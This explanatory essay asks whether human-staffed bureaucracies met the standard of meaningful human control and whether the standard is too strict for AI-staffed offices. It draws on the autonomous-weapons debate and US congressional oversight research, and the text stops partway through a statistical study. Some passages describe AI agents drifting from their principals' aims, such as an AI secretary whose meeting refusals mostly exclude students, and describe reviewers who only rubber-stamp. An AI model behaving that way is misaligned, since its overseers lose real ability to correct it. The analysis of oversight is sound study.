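# Did human-staffed bureaucracies ever meet the standard of meaningful human control?

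## What does meaningful human control require, and why is it said to ask too much?

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging whether people have enough control over an automated system to be morally responsible for what it does. Campaigners coined the phrase in 2013 for weapons that pick and attack targets on their own. Philosophers later defined it more precisely, and writers on medicine, driverless cars and artificial intelligence in general adopted it. It can also apply to whole organizations in which AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) do the work that officials or employees used to do.

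One objection to applying the standard of meaningful human control to organizations is historical. Governments have long acted through bureaucracies, which are large organizations of appointed officials who carry out law or policy under rules and a hierarchy. According to the objection, presidents, ministers and legislatures have only ever had loose control over them, and if human officials never worked under meaningful human control, it seems odd to insist on it for AI ones. Judging this objection first requires an exact definition of the standard, because the phrase began as a campaign demand and had little content for some years.

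### Why a human in the loop was not enough

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organization that works on the harm weapons cause. It addressed an ambiguity in British policy. Ministers had told parliament that weapons would always operate under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as a small technical step. The note considered this legal so long as the controlling system took proper account of the principles of the law of war. Article 36 answered that some human always sets some parameters of a mission and that this alone is not enough, so a promise of "human control" with no further detail excludes very little.

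The organization listed three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to each individual attack, so on this view control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need their own timely consideration.

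Campaigners wanted to exclude the human who is present but does nothing useful. People often describe a system as having a "human in the loop" when a person takes part in each of its decisions. Article 36 (2015), in a briefing for members of parliament, insisted that control must involve more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes, makes the same point one of the two premises of meaningful human control. The other premise is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control.

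Much the same worry applies to offices. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally in place but cannot in practice judge independently. Under pressure of work, reviewers end up simply confirming decisions, and a signature is then poor evidence that anyone could have stopped a harmful one.

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, objects to each of Article 36's three requirements. She argues that the law of war already requires the information Article 36 asks for, and that requiring a positive human action before every attack cancels much of the advantage of autonomy. Accountability comes after the event, and she thinks meaningful control must affect how the system behaves. She would look for human judgment across a weapon's whole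 life, including its design and the decision to send it to a particular place, whereas most discussions consider only the last operator.

It was also unclear what humans were supposed to control. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that the phrase was coming into use without the words "over individual attacks", so that some people meant control over weapon systems and others meant control over their critical functions. This ambiguity matters for organizations because a head who must control every decision of an office that makes thousands a day will fail, whoever the staff are, while one who need only control the office in some general way may succeed by writing a rulebook. The philosophical account that followed avoids the choice by describing control as a relation between human reasons and a system's behaviour, whatever the system's size.

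### Tracking

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) complained that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant, and took one from the debate about free will. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see that he ought to go out and help a stranger in the street, and still be unable to do it. His mechanism does not respond to the reason, so he is not responsible in the ordinary way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the "mechanism" beyond the individual mind to include the machines and procedures through which people act, so the account can be applied to organizations as well as weapons.

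Their first condition is tracking. A system must respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software or hierarchy lie between a person and the final effect. "Respond" has a precise sense here, which they adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false, and would have believed it had it been true. Tracking is the same kind of counterfactual test applied to behaviour, and it runs along two lines:

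- Had the relevant facts been different, the system would have registered the difference. If children had been at the target, it would have detected children.
- Had the relevant human reasons been different, the system would have acted differently.

A good record is not enough, because a system can give correct answers while tracking the wrong property. In an example from image recognition, an algorithm learns to sort photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and gets new pictures right every time. But it is detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background and the husky pictures did not. It would label a husky standing in snow a wolf, and the fault would show only when somebody tested a case like that. A benefits office could fail in the same way if it chose recipients by district and paid the right people for years only because eligible claimants happened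 to live in the same few districts.

For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, this condition requires *sufficient* responsiveness, not perfection. They allow for systems that work by probabilities, and say that in practice people may need to set a reasonable threshold for a given purpose. The threshold depends on the setting, so a robot in healthcare should respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. Designers can also meet the threshold by simplifying the environment, for instance by giving automated cars separate lanes so that they never encounter a cyclist. The account gives no number for the threshold and no procedure for finding one, so two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it passes.

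A system can also meet the standard while serving bad ends. Suppose a commander knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because she wants the military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon is then under meaningful human control, because it responds to her wicked reasons and she is plainly culpable. They regard control as necessary for a system to be morally good but far from sufficient. The account does have moral content, since someone has to decide which reasons are relevant and whose they are (the definition requires only that they be human). But an agency that faithfully carries out a cruel law may be well under control, so its cruelty is not evidence that control is missing.

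Control also doesn't have to be close to the act in time or space. The legal scholar Mark Roorda has argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep enough control even if nobody is involved at the moment of engagement, whereas some critics of autonomous weapons hold that a human must take a decision shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda on the general point, but doubt that existing procedures will be adequate for future weapons. On their account, the humans whose reasons a system tracks can include designers, legislators and policymakers. This makes the standard easier to meet for people who govern from a distance, such as ministers and legislators.

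Even so, Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, finds tracking too strict. He describes a smart thermostat that adjusts his office so that it feels like 72 degrees Fahrenheit to him. A colleague whose medical condition means he could fall ill in a cold room is coming to visit, but Wood is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. The device has failed to respond to a moral reason Wood has, yet he thinks it is obviously under his control and that he is at fault for forgetting to change the setting. The example shows that everyday talk of control is looser than the tracking condition. It has less force against an office that routinely handles morally loaded cases, because a caseworker who ignores illness is failing at the job, not making an occasional error as the thermostat does.

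### Tracing

A system could respond beautifully to reasons and still have nobody behind it who understood what it was doing. The second condition, tracing, deals with that. Its model is the drunk driver, who is in no state to be responsible at the moment of the crash but was responsible earlier, when he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. His responsibility traces back to the earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person at two times to many people and machines. There must be at least one human, among those who design or use the system, who

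- (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and
- (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and the role they occupy.

This requirement is lenient in one respect, because a single person anywhere along the chain can meet it, and that person need only be in a position to understand. A pilot who flies with an automatic collision-avoidance system relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics whose work she cannot check herself. If she did her own checks properly and the system fails because of a design flaw, responsibility traces to the designers rather than to her.

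In another respect it is harder than it looks, because people higher in a hierarchy tend to know less about the details. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to weigh before sending out an autonomous weapon: its range and accuracy, whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, how much supervision the mission needs, whether staff could switch the weapon off at once, whether an enemy could tamper with the software, and how well trained the operators are. Requiring a general to consider all this through an official procedure does not ensure that the general can. Part (b) can fail too, since people who depend on computers for their decisions may come to feel less responsible for the results.

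Their most useful case combines the two failures. A weapon's programmers know its limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs but, for lack of training, overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody has bad intentions, and the two groups together have the necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility. But no single person has both, so the tracing condition fails and the weapon is outside meaningful human control. Considering the groups together does not help, because tracing is partly meant to prevent harm. It requires someone who is both able and motivated to step in beforehand, and here the people who could see the danger think that stepping in is someone else's responsibility.

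Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking and tracing *necessary* conditions, so a system that fails either one lacks meaningful human control. They do not claim that the two together are sufficient, so passing both does not strictly prove that a system has it.

### An office staffed by AI agents

In an AI-staffed organization, AI agents do most of the work that officials or employees would do, but the organization is headed by humans. For example, an office that pays disability benefits might have a human director, who answers to a minister and signs the annual report, and AI agents as caseworkers. The agents read applications, ask for missing documents, decide who qualifies, write the letters and handle the first round of complaints. The director sees summaries and a few cases that the agents refer upward.

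Economists describe arrangements like this in terms of principals and agents. A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. The minister is the legislature's agent and the director's principal. An "AI agent" is a kind of software, but it is also an agent in this older sense when it works for someone. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe principal-agent theory as a theory of delegation under unequal information, in which the agent knows things about the work that the principal does not. The principal responds by specifying what the agent may do, requiring reports, and setting constraints that make deviation detectable. The theory usually assumes that agents have interests of their own, which incentives must align with the principal's. Baum and colleagues think that assumption does not fit AI agents. They replace it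 with misalignment and behavioural drift, meaning that the software may have dispositions that depart from what the principal specified.

One would test the office for tracking by changing a case and seeing what happens. A claimant misses an assessment and loses her payment. Would the decision have been different if she had missed it because she was in hospital? Would the letters change if the minister decided that such claimants deserve a second appointment?

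Single cases may not reveal the failure. Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is sensible because the slot is taken or the topic is marginal. Over a week, however, the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group cares about supervising students and would be appalled by this pattern. Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which bear on the act at hand, from distal reasons, such as plans, values and the commitments of a role. A system can track proximal reasons well and still miss distal ones. The benefits office could fail in the same way if it correctly rejected each incomplete application and so shut out most people without a fixed address. Baum and colleagues consider both conditions demanding for AI agents in ways that the original account did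 not foresee.

Tracing could fail in the office as it does with the weapon. Suppose the engineers at the supplier know that the agents misread certain medical certificates, but consider benefit decisions the ministry's responsibility. The director fully accepts that the public will hold her to account, but believes that the agents read certificates better than people do. No one then meets the condition, even though a human heads the office and every report is signed.

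### The demandingness objection

Arguments that the standard is too strict have already appeared in the weapons debate. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, observed that many supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons back the standard because they expect such weapons to fail it. They replied that any usable concept must fit the varied ways people have used weapons so far. A fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range may have seconds to decide, relies entirely on sensors and processors for information, and leaves computers to guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful human control. Roff and Moyes left open how far current practice should shape expectations for the future, listing this as a matter for negotiation, given that human control over existing military systems is already limited.

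Wood makes a different complaint, that some versions of the standard are "bans in disguise". He means versions that require human input or oversight while the system is running, which a fully autonomous system lacks by definition. The account of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven escapes this complaint, since it lets people exercise control from far away and long before. It does not so easily escape an argument from the record of human organizations. Set out in steps, that argument, the demandingness objection, runs as follows:

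1. Human-staffed bureaucracies have never been under meaningful human control.
2. AI-staffed organizations do not differ from human-staffed ones in any way that would justify a stricter standard.
3. Where two kinds of organization do not differ in a relevant way, demanding more control over one than over the other is an unfair double standard.
4. Therefore meaningful human control is too strict a standard for AI-staffed organizations.

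Premise 1 is an empirical claim about the human baseline, the degree of control that principals have actually had over bureaucracies, so evidence about legislatures, ministers, caseworkers and scandals can support or undermine it. Premise 3 is normative, and no finding about any agency could settle it. If the baseline fails a standard, for example, one may still doubt whether that discredits the standard or the baseline. Premise 2 is mixed. It involves the factual question of whether AI staff work faster than human officials, are harder to understand or obey more readily, and the normative question of whether any of these differences warrants stricter control.

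The empirical premise is also easy to misjudge. Loose steering by a president or a parliament does not establish it, because the account allows remote control and requires only sufficient responsiveness. Cruel or foolish policies do not establish it either, since a system under control can pursue bad ends. But a defender of the objection needs to show only that bureaucracies failed one of the two conditions. A fair comparison must also, at least to begin with, apply the same threshold for sufficient responsiveness to a benefits office whether its caseworkers are human or AI.

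## Does a bureaucracy pass the test because its staff are human?

The same threshold can be easier for one office to meet than another, because tracking depends on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human and relevant in the circumstances, without specifying whose they must be. For a weapon, only a few people's reasons could count, but a ministry has thousands of officials with their own moral views. On a permissive enough reading, it would pass simply because people work there.

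The definition allows at least three readings:

- On the *staff reading*, it is enough that the organization responds to the moral reasons of any human who works in it.
- On the *principal reading*, it must respond to the reasons of its political principals, such as the minister and the legislature.
- On the *public reading*, it must respond to the reasons of the people it serves, including both the claimants and everyone else who pays for the office and lives under its decisions.

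### An official refuses an order

Suppose the disability benefits office in the earlier example has human caseworkers, and that by statute it may not stop a payment over a missed assessment until it has asked the claimant for an explanation. To save money, the minister orders the office to stop payments as soon as a claimant misses an assessment. One caseworker believes the order is unlawful and refuses to apply it to a case she is handling. Her refusal stands, and the claimant's payments continue.

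On the staff reading, the office tracked human moral reasons, because the outcome depended on the caseworker's judgment about the law. Had she thought the order lawful, the payment would have stopped. The office would have passed even if the director had given the file to a colleague who believes that officials should do what elected ministers tell them, since he would also have had a moral reason for his decision. The office would fail only if its decisions depended on nobody's moral reasons, for instance if it decided cases by the order in which files arrived.

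The principal reading gives a less clear result because the office has two principals who want different things. The office has failed to track the minister, who wanted the payment to stop. It has tracked the legislature if the caseworker is right about the law, but neither principal if she is wrong and the legislature had left the matter to the minister.

One way to compare the two principals is by how near their reasons are to the decision. Philosophers writing about driverless cars rank reasons by how closely they bear on what the system does. A driver's intention to turn right is near, her plan to go home is more distant, and traffic law, which expresses the government's reasons rather than hers, is more distant still. Distance depends partly on time and partly on generality, and only the relative order matters. A rover on Mars that obeys a steering command from Earth some 14 minutes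 late is still following a near reason. People often have distant reasons without any near ones. A train passenger wants to arrive by noon but has no view on the speed at each bend, much as a minister may want claimants paid by Friday but have no view on any particular letter.

The same work offers a simple rule for resolving conflicts, under which the car follows the nearest reason that does not clash with a more distant one. For example, a driver wants to get home and would rather not stop at an accident, but the law obliges him to help, so the car overrides the accelerator and pulls over. If the benefits office worked like this, it would follow the minister's orders except where statute forbids them, and tracking would require officials to refuse unlawful orders. But this ranking is a policy choice, and designers could give more weight to near reasons to protect the user's freedom. A government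 could also tell its officials to obey first and leave questions of legality to the courts. The caseworker's refusal would then be a failure of tracking even if she had read the statute correctly.

On the public reading, the example has no definite answer until someone specifies the public's reasons. The claimant wants her payment. Some of the minister's voters may have wanted this cut, while others would be alarmed that an office can stop a payment without asking why. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, follow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in holding that public bodies are legitimate only so far as the public can trust them to work reliably towards elected representatives' goals. If the public's reasons reach the office only through those representatives, the public reading adds little to the principal reading. The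 two readings differ more where people can affect decisions directly, through appeals and complaints or because the official at the counter listens to them.

### The reasons people act on and the reasons they have

The caseworker only *believes* that the order is unlawful, so it matters that "reason" has two meanings. A motivating reason is what a person acts on, roughly a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who carries an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason, but the weather gives her no normative one.

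There is a good argument that tracking should be about normative reasons, although most discussions of it are about intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. The standard comes from a theory of responsibility that is meant to explain why, for example, a drug addict lacks control. The addict acts on a desire for the drug and a belief that taking it will satisfy the desire, so his behaviour follows his motivating reasons closely, but he cannot respond to the reasons he has for stopping. Control in that theory therefore seems to require responsiveness to normative reasons.

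If so, the staff reading becomes much less permissive. The office no longer passes merely because the caseworker acted on her conscience; she also has to be right that there was good reason to refuse. But this version would probably make it hard to distinguish an office that nobody controls from one that somebody controls for bad ends. The commander's unlawful attack passed as controlled because the weapon followed the reasons she acted on. The reasons she *had* counted against the attack, so a test based on normative reasons would probably put the weapon outside her control.

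It is also unclear whether normative reasons belong to anyone in particular. Some seem to, such as my reason to visit my mother, which I have because she is *my* mother. Philosophers call these reasons agent-relative. Agent-neutral reasons are the same for everybody, and classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are of this kind, since everyone has the same reason to increase total happiness. On that view, the minister, the caseworker and the claimant all have the same normative reasons concerning this payment, so the three readings become the same. The only remaining question is whether the office did what there was most reason to do. Tracking could then not help us identify who was responsible, and we would have to rely entirely on tracing.

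Few people think about public office in this way. An official's oath and a minister's mandate appear to give each of them reasons that the other lacks, and if they do, the two readings remain distinct. Motivating reasons are also easier to use when comparing real organizations, because letters and speeches can show what a minister wanted, whereas the parties often disagree about what she had most reason to want.

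### Two pictures of the official

The readings rest on two ideas of what an official is for. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber described a type of authority that rests on belief in the validity of statutes and in competence under rational rules. The modern "servant of the state" exercises this authority, and people obey it by meeting their statutory obligations. Weber's ideal official, as Schmitz and Bryson describe him, executes a superior's order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". Weber compared a fully developed bureaucracy to a machine. Schmitz and Bryson use Christopher Hood and Martin Lodge's idea of a "public service bargain" to explain what the official gets in return. Officials give up much of their discretion, the room that rules and supervision leave them to decide. In exchange they get a secure career and carry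 little or no blame for decisions that comply with the rules.

This picture fits the principal reading. The office tracks its principals because officials don't act on their own reasons, and being human helps with tracking only by enabling them to pass instructions on faithfully. Weber's official would normally apply the minister's order. It is less clear what he should do if the order is unlawful, since the minister's authority to give orders comes from the law.

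In the other picture, the official has moral judgment and should use it. In *The machinery of government*, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2020) considers it hopelessly outdated to model government as elected politicians making decisions and loyal public servants carrying them out. According to a review by Verret-Hamelin (2021), *La vocation libérale du bureaucrate*, administrations with large discretionary powers can be politically legitimate as long as they protect the founding principles of liberalism. An official who refused an order because it threatened the rule of law could then say that she was relying on principles of the state she serves, not on a private opinion. Drawing on Heath, Schmitz and Bryson also list benefits of a public service that is slow to change direction: it keeps daily services running, plans beyond the next election, makes better use of the state's information and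 corrects governments that change course too sharply.

Bernardo Zacka's *When the State Meets the Street* (2017) examines officials who deal with the public face to face. Their instructions contain demands that can conflict, and somebody has to decide what these mean for the person at the counter. Zacka (2018) argues that such problems are intrinsic to implementation, so a bureaucracy cannot be just an instrument for executing policy. He does not assume that officials judge well, and the book describes three pathologies, which he calls the indifferent, the enforcer and the caregiver. In the benefits office, an enforcer preoccupied with cheating might welcome the minister's order. A caregiver might resist it even if it were lawful, and an indifferent official might apply it without asking whether it was lawful.

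Schmitz and Bryson find in Zacka's work an argument for employing officials with different moral dispositions. These dispositions correct and complement one another, and the mix allows some officials to question instructions or blow the whistle. This gives some support to the staff reading, because it makes officials' own reasons part of how the organization works. But even these officials have discretion so that they can apply statutes to cases the drafters did not foresee, not so that they can pursue policies of their own.

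### What changes when AI agents replace the caseworkers

Suppose AI agents replace every caseworker. The office must still respond to the relevant human moral reasons, but the agents are not human, so their own reasons for refusing an order do not count. An agent's refusal helps the office pass only if it reflects the reasons of some human, such as an engineer who built the agent to check orders against statute, or the legislators who passed the statute. The claimant's file no longer goes to a person who might think the order wrong. The only humans left in the organization are the director and perhaps a few reviewers.

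The benefits office has therefore lost the easiest way to meet the standard, although the standard itself has not changed. While the office employed human caseworkers, it could satisfy the staff reading without anybody designing it to do so. Now it has to ensure that its decision in each case reflects the reasons of its heads, the legislature or the public, and that this can be verified.

Schmitz and Bryson are concerned with legitimacy rather than meaningful human control, but their framework responds to a related loss. They argue that AI systems cannot be moral agents within a bureaucracy, because accountability there works through penalties that people reliably want to avoid, such as losing rank or liberty. An engineer can make an AI system respond to incentives and can remove the response just as easily. AI should therefore serve as the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of the organization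 while humans decide its direction. The framework has three requirements:

1. Maintain clear and just human lines of accountability for every decision that AI affects.
2. Make sure that humans can verify that the systems work correctly in their setting.
3. Introduce AI only where it does not inhibit either the faithful implementation of legislation or the long-term stability that a public service provides.

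The accountability requirement resembles the tracing condition, since someone must be able to answer for the result. The verification requirement is relevant to both conditions. Schmitz and Bryson think it can be met even if nobody understands a model's inner workings, because a person can often check an output against the input. For example, if a system marks the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether it found the right ones.

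The stability requirement concerns what human staff contribute by differing from one another. Schmitz and Bryson warn that AI could seriously weaken a bureaucracy's ability to resist even formally "legitimate" bouts of policy extremism. They add that earlier computer systems tended to move discretion from many front-line officials to a fairly small number of system designers and data analysts. Their remedy assumes that individual human officials still steer the organization through their discretion. An AI-staffed organization has few such officials and may be unable to satisfy the framework at all.

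None of this implies that an AI-staffed office would do worse on the other readings. In 2016 a driver died when his Tesla, in its "autopilot" mode, failed to recognize a lorry crossing the road. The car responded to his near reasons, since it would have slowed if he had pressed the brake, but not to his more distant reason, which was to arrive safely. Better automation could have increased his control by detecting the lorry or noticing that he wasn't ready to take over, without requiring him to steer more. Similarly, AI caseworkers might apply a statute more evenly than a mixture of enforcers and caregivers would, and so track the legislature's reasons better than the people they replaced.

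### Was the staff reading ever about control?

A defender of meaningful human control can reply that the loss is not a loss of control. In an office where every caseworker follows her own conscience and nobody above her can change what she does, each decision responds to some human's moral reasons, so the office passes the test on the staff reading. Yet the minister, the legislature and the public have no influence over it, so nobody controls the office as a whole, even though each caseworker controls her own decisions.

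Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven provide some support for this reply. They compare a system that no human properly understands and endorses to a brainwashed person, whose behaviour responds to *someone's* reasons but not to his own. They make the comparison when explaining tracing, but it also suggests that responding to just anyone's reasons is not enough. Similarly, they say that a driverless car should obey the traffic rules that society sets through its public authorities, and sometimes unwritten conventions, but possibly not an individual driver's idiosyncratic interpretation of them.

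The reply refutes the claim that an organization is under control merely because it employs people. It is less convincing about responsibility, which the standard is meant to protect. A caseworker who stops or continues a payment generally knows what she is doing and can be asked to justify it. If an AI agent takes her place, the nearest person who could answer for the decision is further removed from it and has probably never seen the file. Human staff may therefore provide a responsible person for each case even when nobody governs the whole organization. How much this is worth depends partly on the bargain Schmitz and Bryson describe, because officials who bear little blame for following the rules are poor substitutes for someone who answers for the rules themselves.

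Accepting the reply also makes one premise of the demandingness objection more plausible, namely that human bureaucracies were never under meaningful human control. On the staff reading, they pass the tracking condition easily, so the premise would have to rest on tracing alone. Without that reading, they no longer pass tracking so easily. Critics of AI staffing therefore can't credit human offices with control because people work in them and then dismiss the staff's reasons as irrelevant when an official defies her minister. On the principal reading, her defiance counts against control unless the law supports her, even if it is admirable. Whether human bureaucracies pass on that reading depends more on how far the wishes of legislatures, presidents and ministers shape ordinary decisions than on rare refusals.

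## How closely do legislatures and presidents steer their agencies?

Most research on whether politicians control their officials is about the United States, where Congress creates and funds federal agencies by statute and the president appoints their heads and directs much of their work. Woodrow Wilson, then a political scientist, wrote in 1885 that the committees of Congress "may command, but they cannot superintend the execution of their commands". If that is still true, American agencies do badly at tracking the reasons of at least one of their principals, Congress. Scholars argued about this for decades with little evidence of what happens after a committee gives its commands. The first large measurements date from the last ten years.

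### Patrols, alarms and procedures

The political scientist Mathew McCubbins writes in *Abdication or Delegation?* that an agency can depart from what Congress wants when it can act first without asking, its aims differ from those of Congress, and Congress has no effective way to undo the result. Congress often has no effective way because overturning an agency's decision usually takes a new law, which both chambers must pass and the president may veto. An agency that keeps one chamber or the president on its side can therefore be fairly safe from being overruled.

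Congress also seemed to do little to supervise agencies, and many scholars concluded that it had given its power away. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, answered that these scholars were looking for the wrong kind of supervision. Legislators can search for misconduct themselves, which McCubbins and Schwartz called police-patrol oversight, or wait until somebody complains, which they called fire-alarm oversight. Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms, which take less of their time, direct them to problems that voters or organized groups care about, and let them claim credit for the remedy, whereas patrols may turn up faults that don't matter to anyone who votes for them.

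On this view, an office that no committee has examined for years may still be under control. If the disability benefits office began rejecting valid claims, a claimants' charity would write to its representatives, and the director knows this. Officials stay within limits because they expect trouble if they cross them, which McCubbins calls the law of anticipated reactions. This fits the tracking condition quite well, since the threat can shape officials' behaviour even if nobody has to carry it out.

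After an alarm, however, individual legislators still have to decide to intervene, and Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars knew much less about those decisions than about the rules surrounding them. Someone also has to sound the alarm. McCubbins himself notes that members of Congress lose nothing politically when scattered, unorganized people stay silent, because such people are unlikely to become an electoral force. A benefits office supervised in this way responds to complaints, which often accompany harm, but claimants without a fixed address or a charity to help them may complain very little even when they suffer a good deal of harm.

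Legislators can also exert control before an agency acts. McCubbins, with Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, argued in the late 1980s that Congress steers agencies by fixing the procedures they must follow. The main example is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires an agency making a rule to announce that it is considering the issue, invite comments from anyone interested, and connect its decision to the evidence it received. This stops an agency from presenting Congress with a finished policy that already has a set of supporters. Legislators also learn who stands to win or lose, and they have months in which to object.

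Procedures can also favour one side, which McCubbins calls stacking the deck. When Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission, it required the commission to contract with outsiders ("offerors") to write safety rules. But the commission's budget for the whole approval process would not have covered the cost, so only groups prepared to pay for the work themselves became offerors. Congress could therefore influence who wrote the rules without dictating their content.

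Under the tracking condition, this is control by design, and a procedure can keep an agency acting on a legislature's reasons for decades after its members have left office. But the procedure may not produce what they wanted. When the agency that ran Medicare (the public health insurance programme for older Americans) overhauled its payments to doctors, it invited comments as required. It then responded more to the doctors who expected to lose fees than to those the reform was supposed to benefit.

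### Moe's objection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, became a test case for these theories. In the late 1970s it proposed ambitious rules for whole industries, and Congress turned against it. Many observers thought the agency was out of control. Scholars who believed that Congress dominates its agencies replied that the commission had been doing what its overseers in Congress wanted, and that it got into trouble because it kept doing so after new members with different views replaced them.

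The political scientist Terry Moe found this argument unconvincing. In 1987 he wrote that the theory of congressional dominance pointed to rewards and punishments and assumed that they changed how agencies behaved. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, quote his verdict that the theory offers "little more than an assertion". Moe argued that officials have aims and resources of their own and may ignore or sidestep the wishes of Congress even when Congress controls their budget.

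The rarity of congressional hearings is consistent with both weak and strong control of agencies. Feinstein (2018) observes in *Congress in the Administrative State* that those who think Congress has abdicated cite it as evidence of neglect, while those who think Congress dominates say that good procedures and watchful interest groups make hearings unnecessary. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) had described a similar disagreement over delegation in *Learning from Oversight*. Some scholars assumed that agency experts would systematically mislead legislators, and others assumed that oversight was enough to prevent it.

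Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, reports that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. This makes it harder to claim that legislators have stopped paying attention, but the amount of oversight can't show how closely they steer agencies, because officials may ignore it. Tracking depends on whether an agency would have acted differently had the legislature wanted something else. The nearest practical substitute for observing this is to compare what agencies do after Congress has pressed them with what similar agencies do when it has not.

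### What happens after a hearing

Feinstein, a legal scholar, made a comparison of this kind across the whole federal government. He begins with a case from 2000, when the public learned that faulty Firestone tyres had caused more than a hundred deaths. Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to build, by mid-2002, a system for collecting manufacturers' data on accident claims. The agency, with more industry-friendly officials in charge after the 2000 election, delayed the work. In February 2002 a House subcommittee publicly criticized its administrator, and within the year the agency had completed the first phase of the system. Two years later it used the system to issue a recall.

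This apparent success for oversight cannot by itself show what the hearing contributed, because an agency may also improve without a hearing or fail to improve after one. At the same hearing, legislators attacked the agency for missing another deadline, on a rule requiring cars to warn drivers about underinflated tyres. The agency then issued a rule so weak that a federal court struck it down as contrary to the statute, and more than two and a half years after the hearing there was still no valid rule. Meanwhile, the agency took the advice of its inspector general, an official who audits it from inside, to have analysts check one another's work, a subject legislators had never raised.

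Feinstein assembled 14,431 "infractions" from 1991 to 2012, which he defined as criticisms of an agency that Congress might plausibly take up. He took them from inspectors' reports, the lists of management challenges that Congress's auditor publishes, and editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They ranged from wasted money to weak enforcement. He sorted them by agency and into 42 subjects, and counted an infraction as having had a hearing if Congress held one on the same agency and subject within twelve months. He counted it as recurring if the same agency and subject appeared again in his sources in the year after that.

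Feinstein paired each of the 5,202 infractions that received a hearing with a similar one that did not. Committees may choose problems that are unusually serious or unusually easy to fix, so simply comparing infractions with and without hearings would be misleading. Both infractions in a pair came from the same two-year Congress and concerned the same subject. Feinstein also matched them as closely as possible on how much criticism they had attracted, what kind of agency was involved, and how far the political views of the agency, the committee and Congress differed from one another.

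Infractions recurred in 40.9% of cases without a congressional hearing and in 33.3% of cases with one, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. In his abstract, Feinstein gives this difference as 18.5%, which is its share of the higher rate. Congress would have to hold hearings on about thirteen infractions to prevent one recurrence. The effect was roughly similar whether or not one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. For the most politically sensitive infractions, such as disputes over rules and grants or the conduct of appointees, the estimated reduction was 14.6%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

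These results are evidence that hearings influence agencies, though "recurrence" is a rough measure. A problem counts as recurring when a critic mentions the same broad subject again, so an agency could fix one problem with its grants and still be recorded as having a recurrence because of another. A problem may also drop out of the newspapers without anybody solving it. Feinstein acknowledges that he could not match infractions on every relevant factor, such as how much they mattered to donors or to a particular legislator. He also leaves open why hearings work. Officials may fear new legislation or dislike public embarrassment, or the agency may promote people who want the change.

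Congress is also not a single principal. Committees hold the hearings, but only Congress as a whole can pass a law to punish an agency. A committee whose views are far from its chamber's may avoid hearings, since a hearing might prompt the chamber to pass a law the committee dislikes. Feinstein found that hearings were more likely when the committee's views were close to the chamber's. A committee may therefore ignore a fire alarm, in which case the agency tracks the committee's reasons at the expense of the legislature's.

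### Twenty years of improper payments

Ban and Hill chose improper payments, a problem on which the principals agree. These are payments that an agency should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, under the applicable rules. Agencies find them by checking a sample of the previous year's payments. The estimated total was $247 billion in the 2022 fiscal year and more than $2.4 trillion since 2003. Both parties want the total to fall, as have presidents from each, so Congress should be able to steer agencies on this problem if it can steer them at all.

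Congress has tried, passing five statutes on the subject and holding dozens of hearings, including thirty in fiscal years 2010 to 2012. At a 2016 hearing, the chair of a House subcommittee told the health department that he wanted to know what it would do differently before the next annual report, not hear again that the matter was important. Committee staff told Ban and Hill that this sort of pressure works by making senior officials prioritize a problem.

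To measure the effect, Ban and Hill used agencies' reported rates between 2000 and 2021 in a model that can be written as

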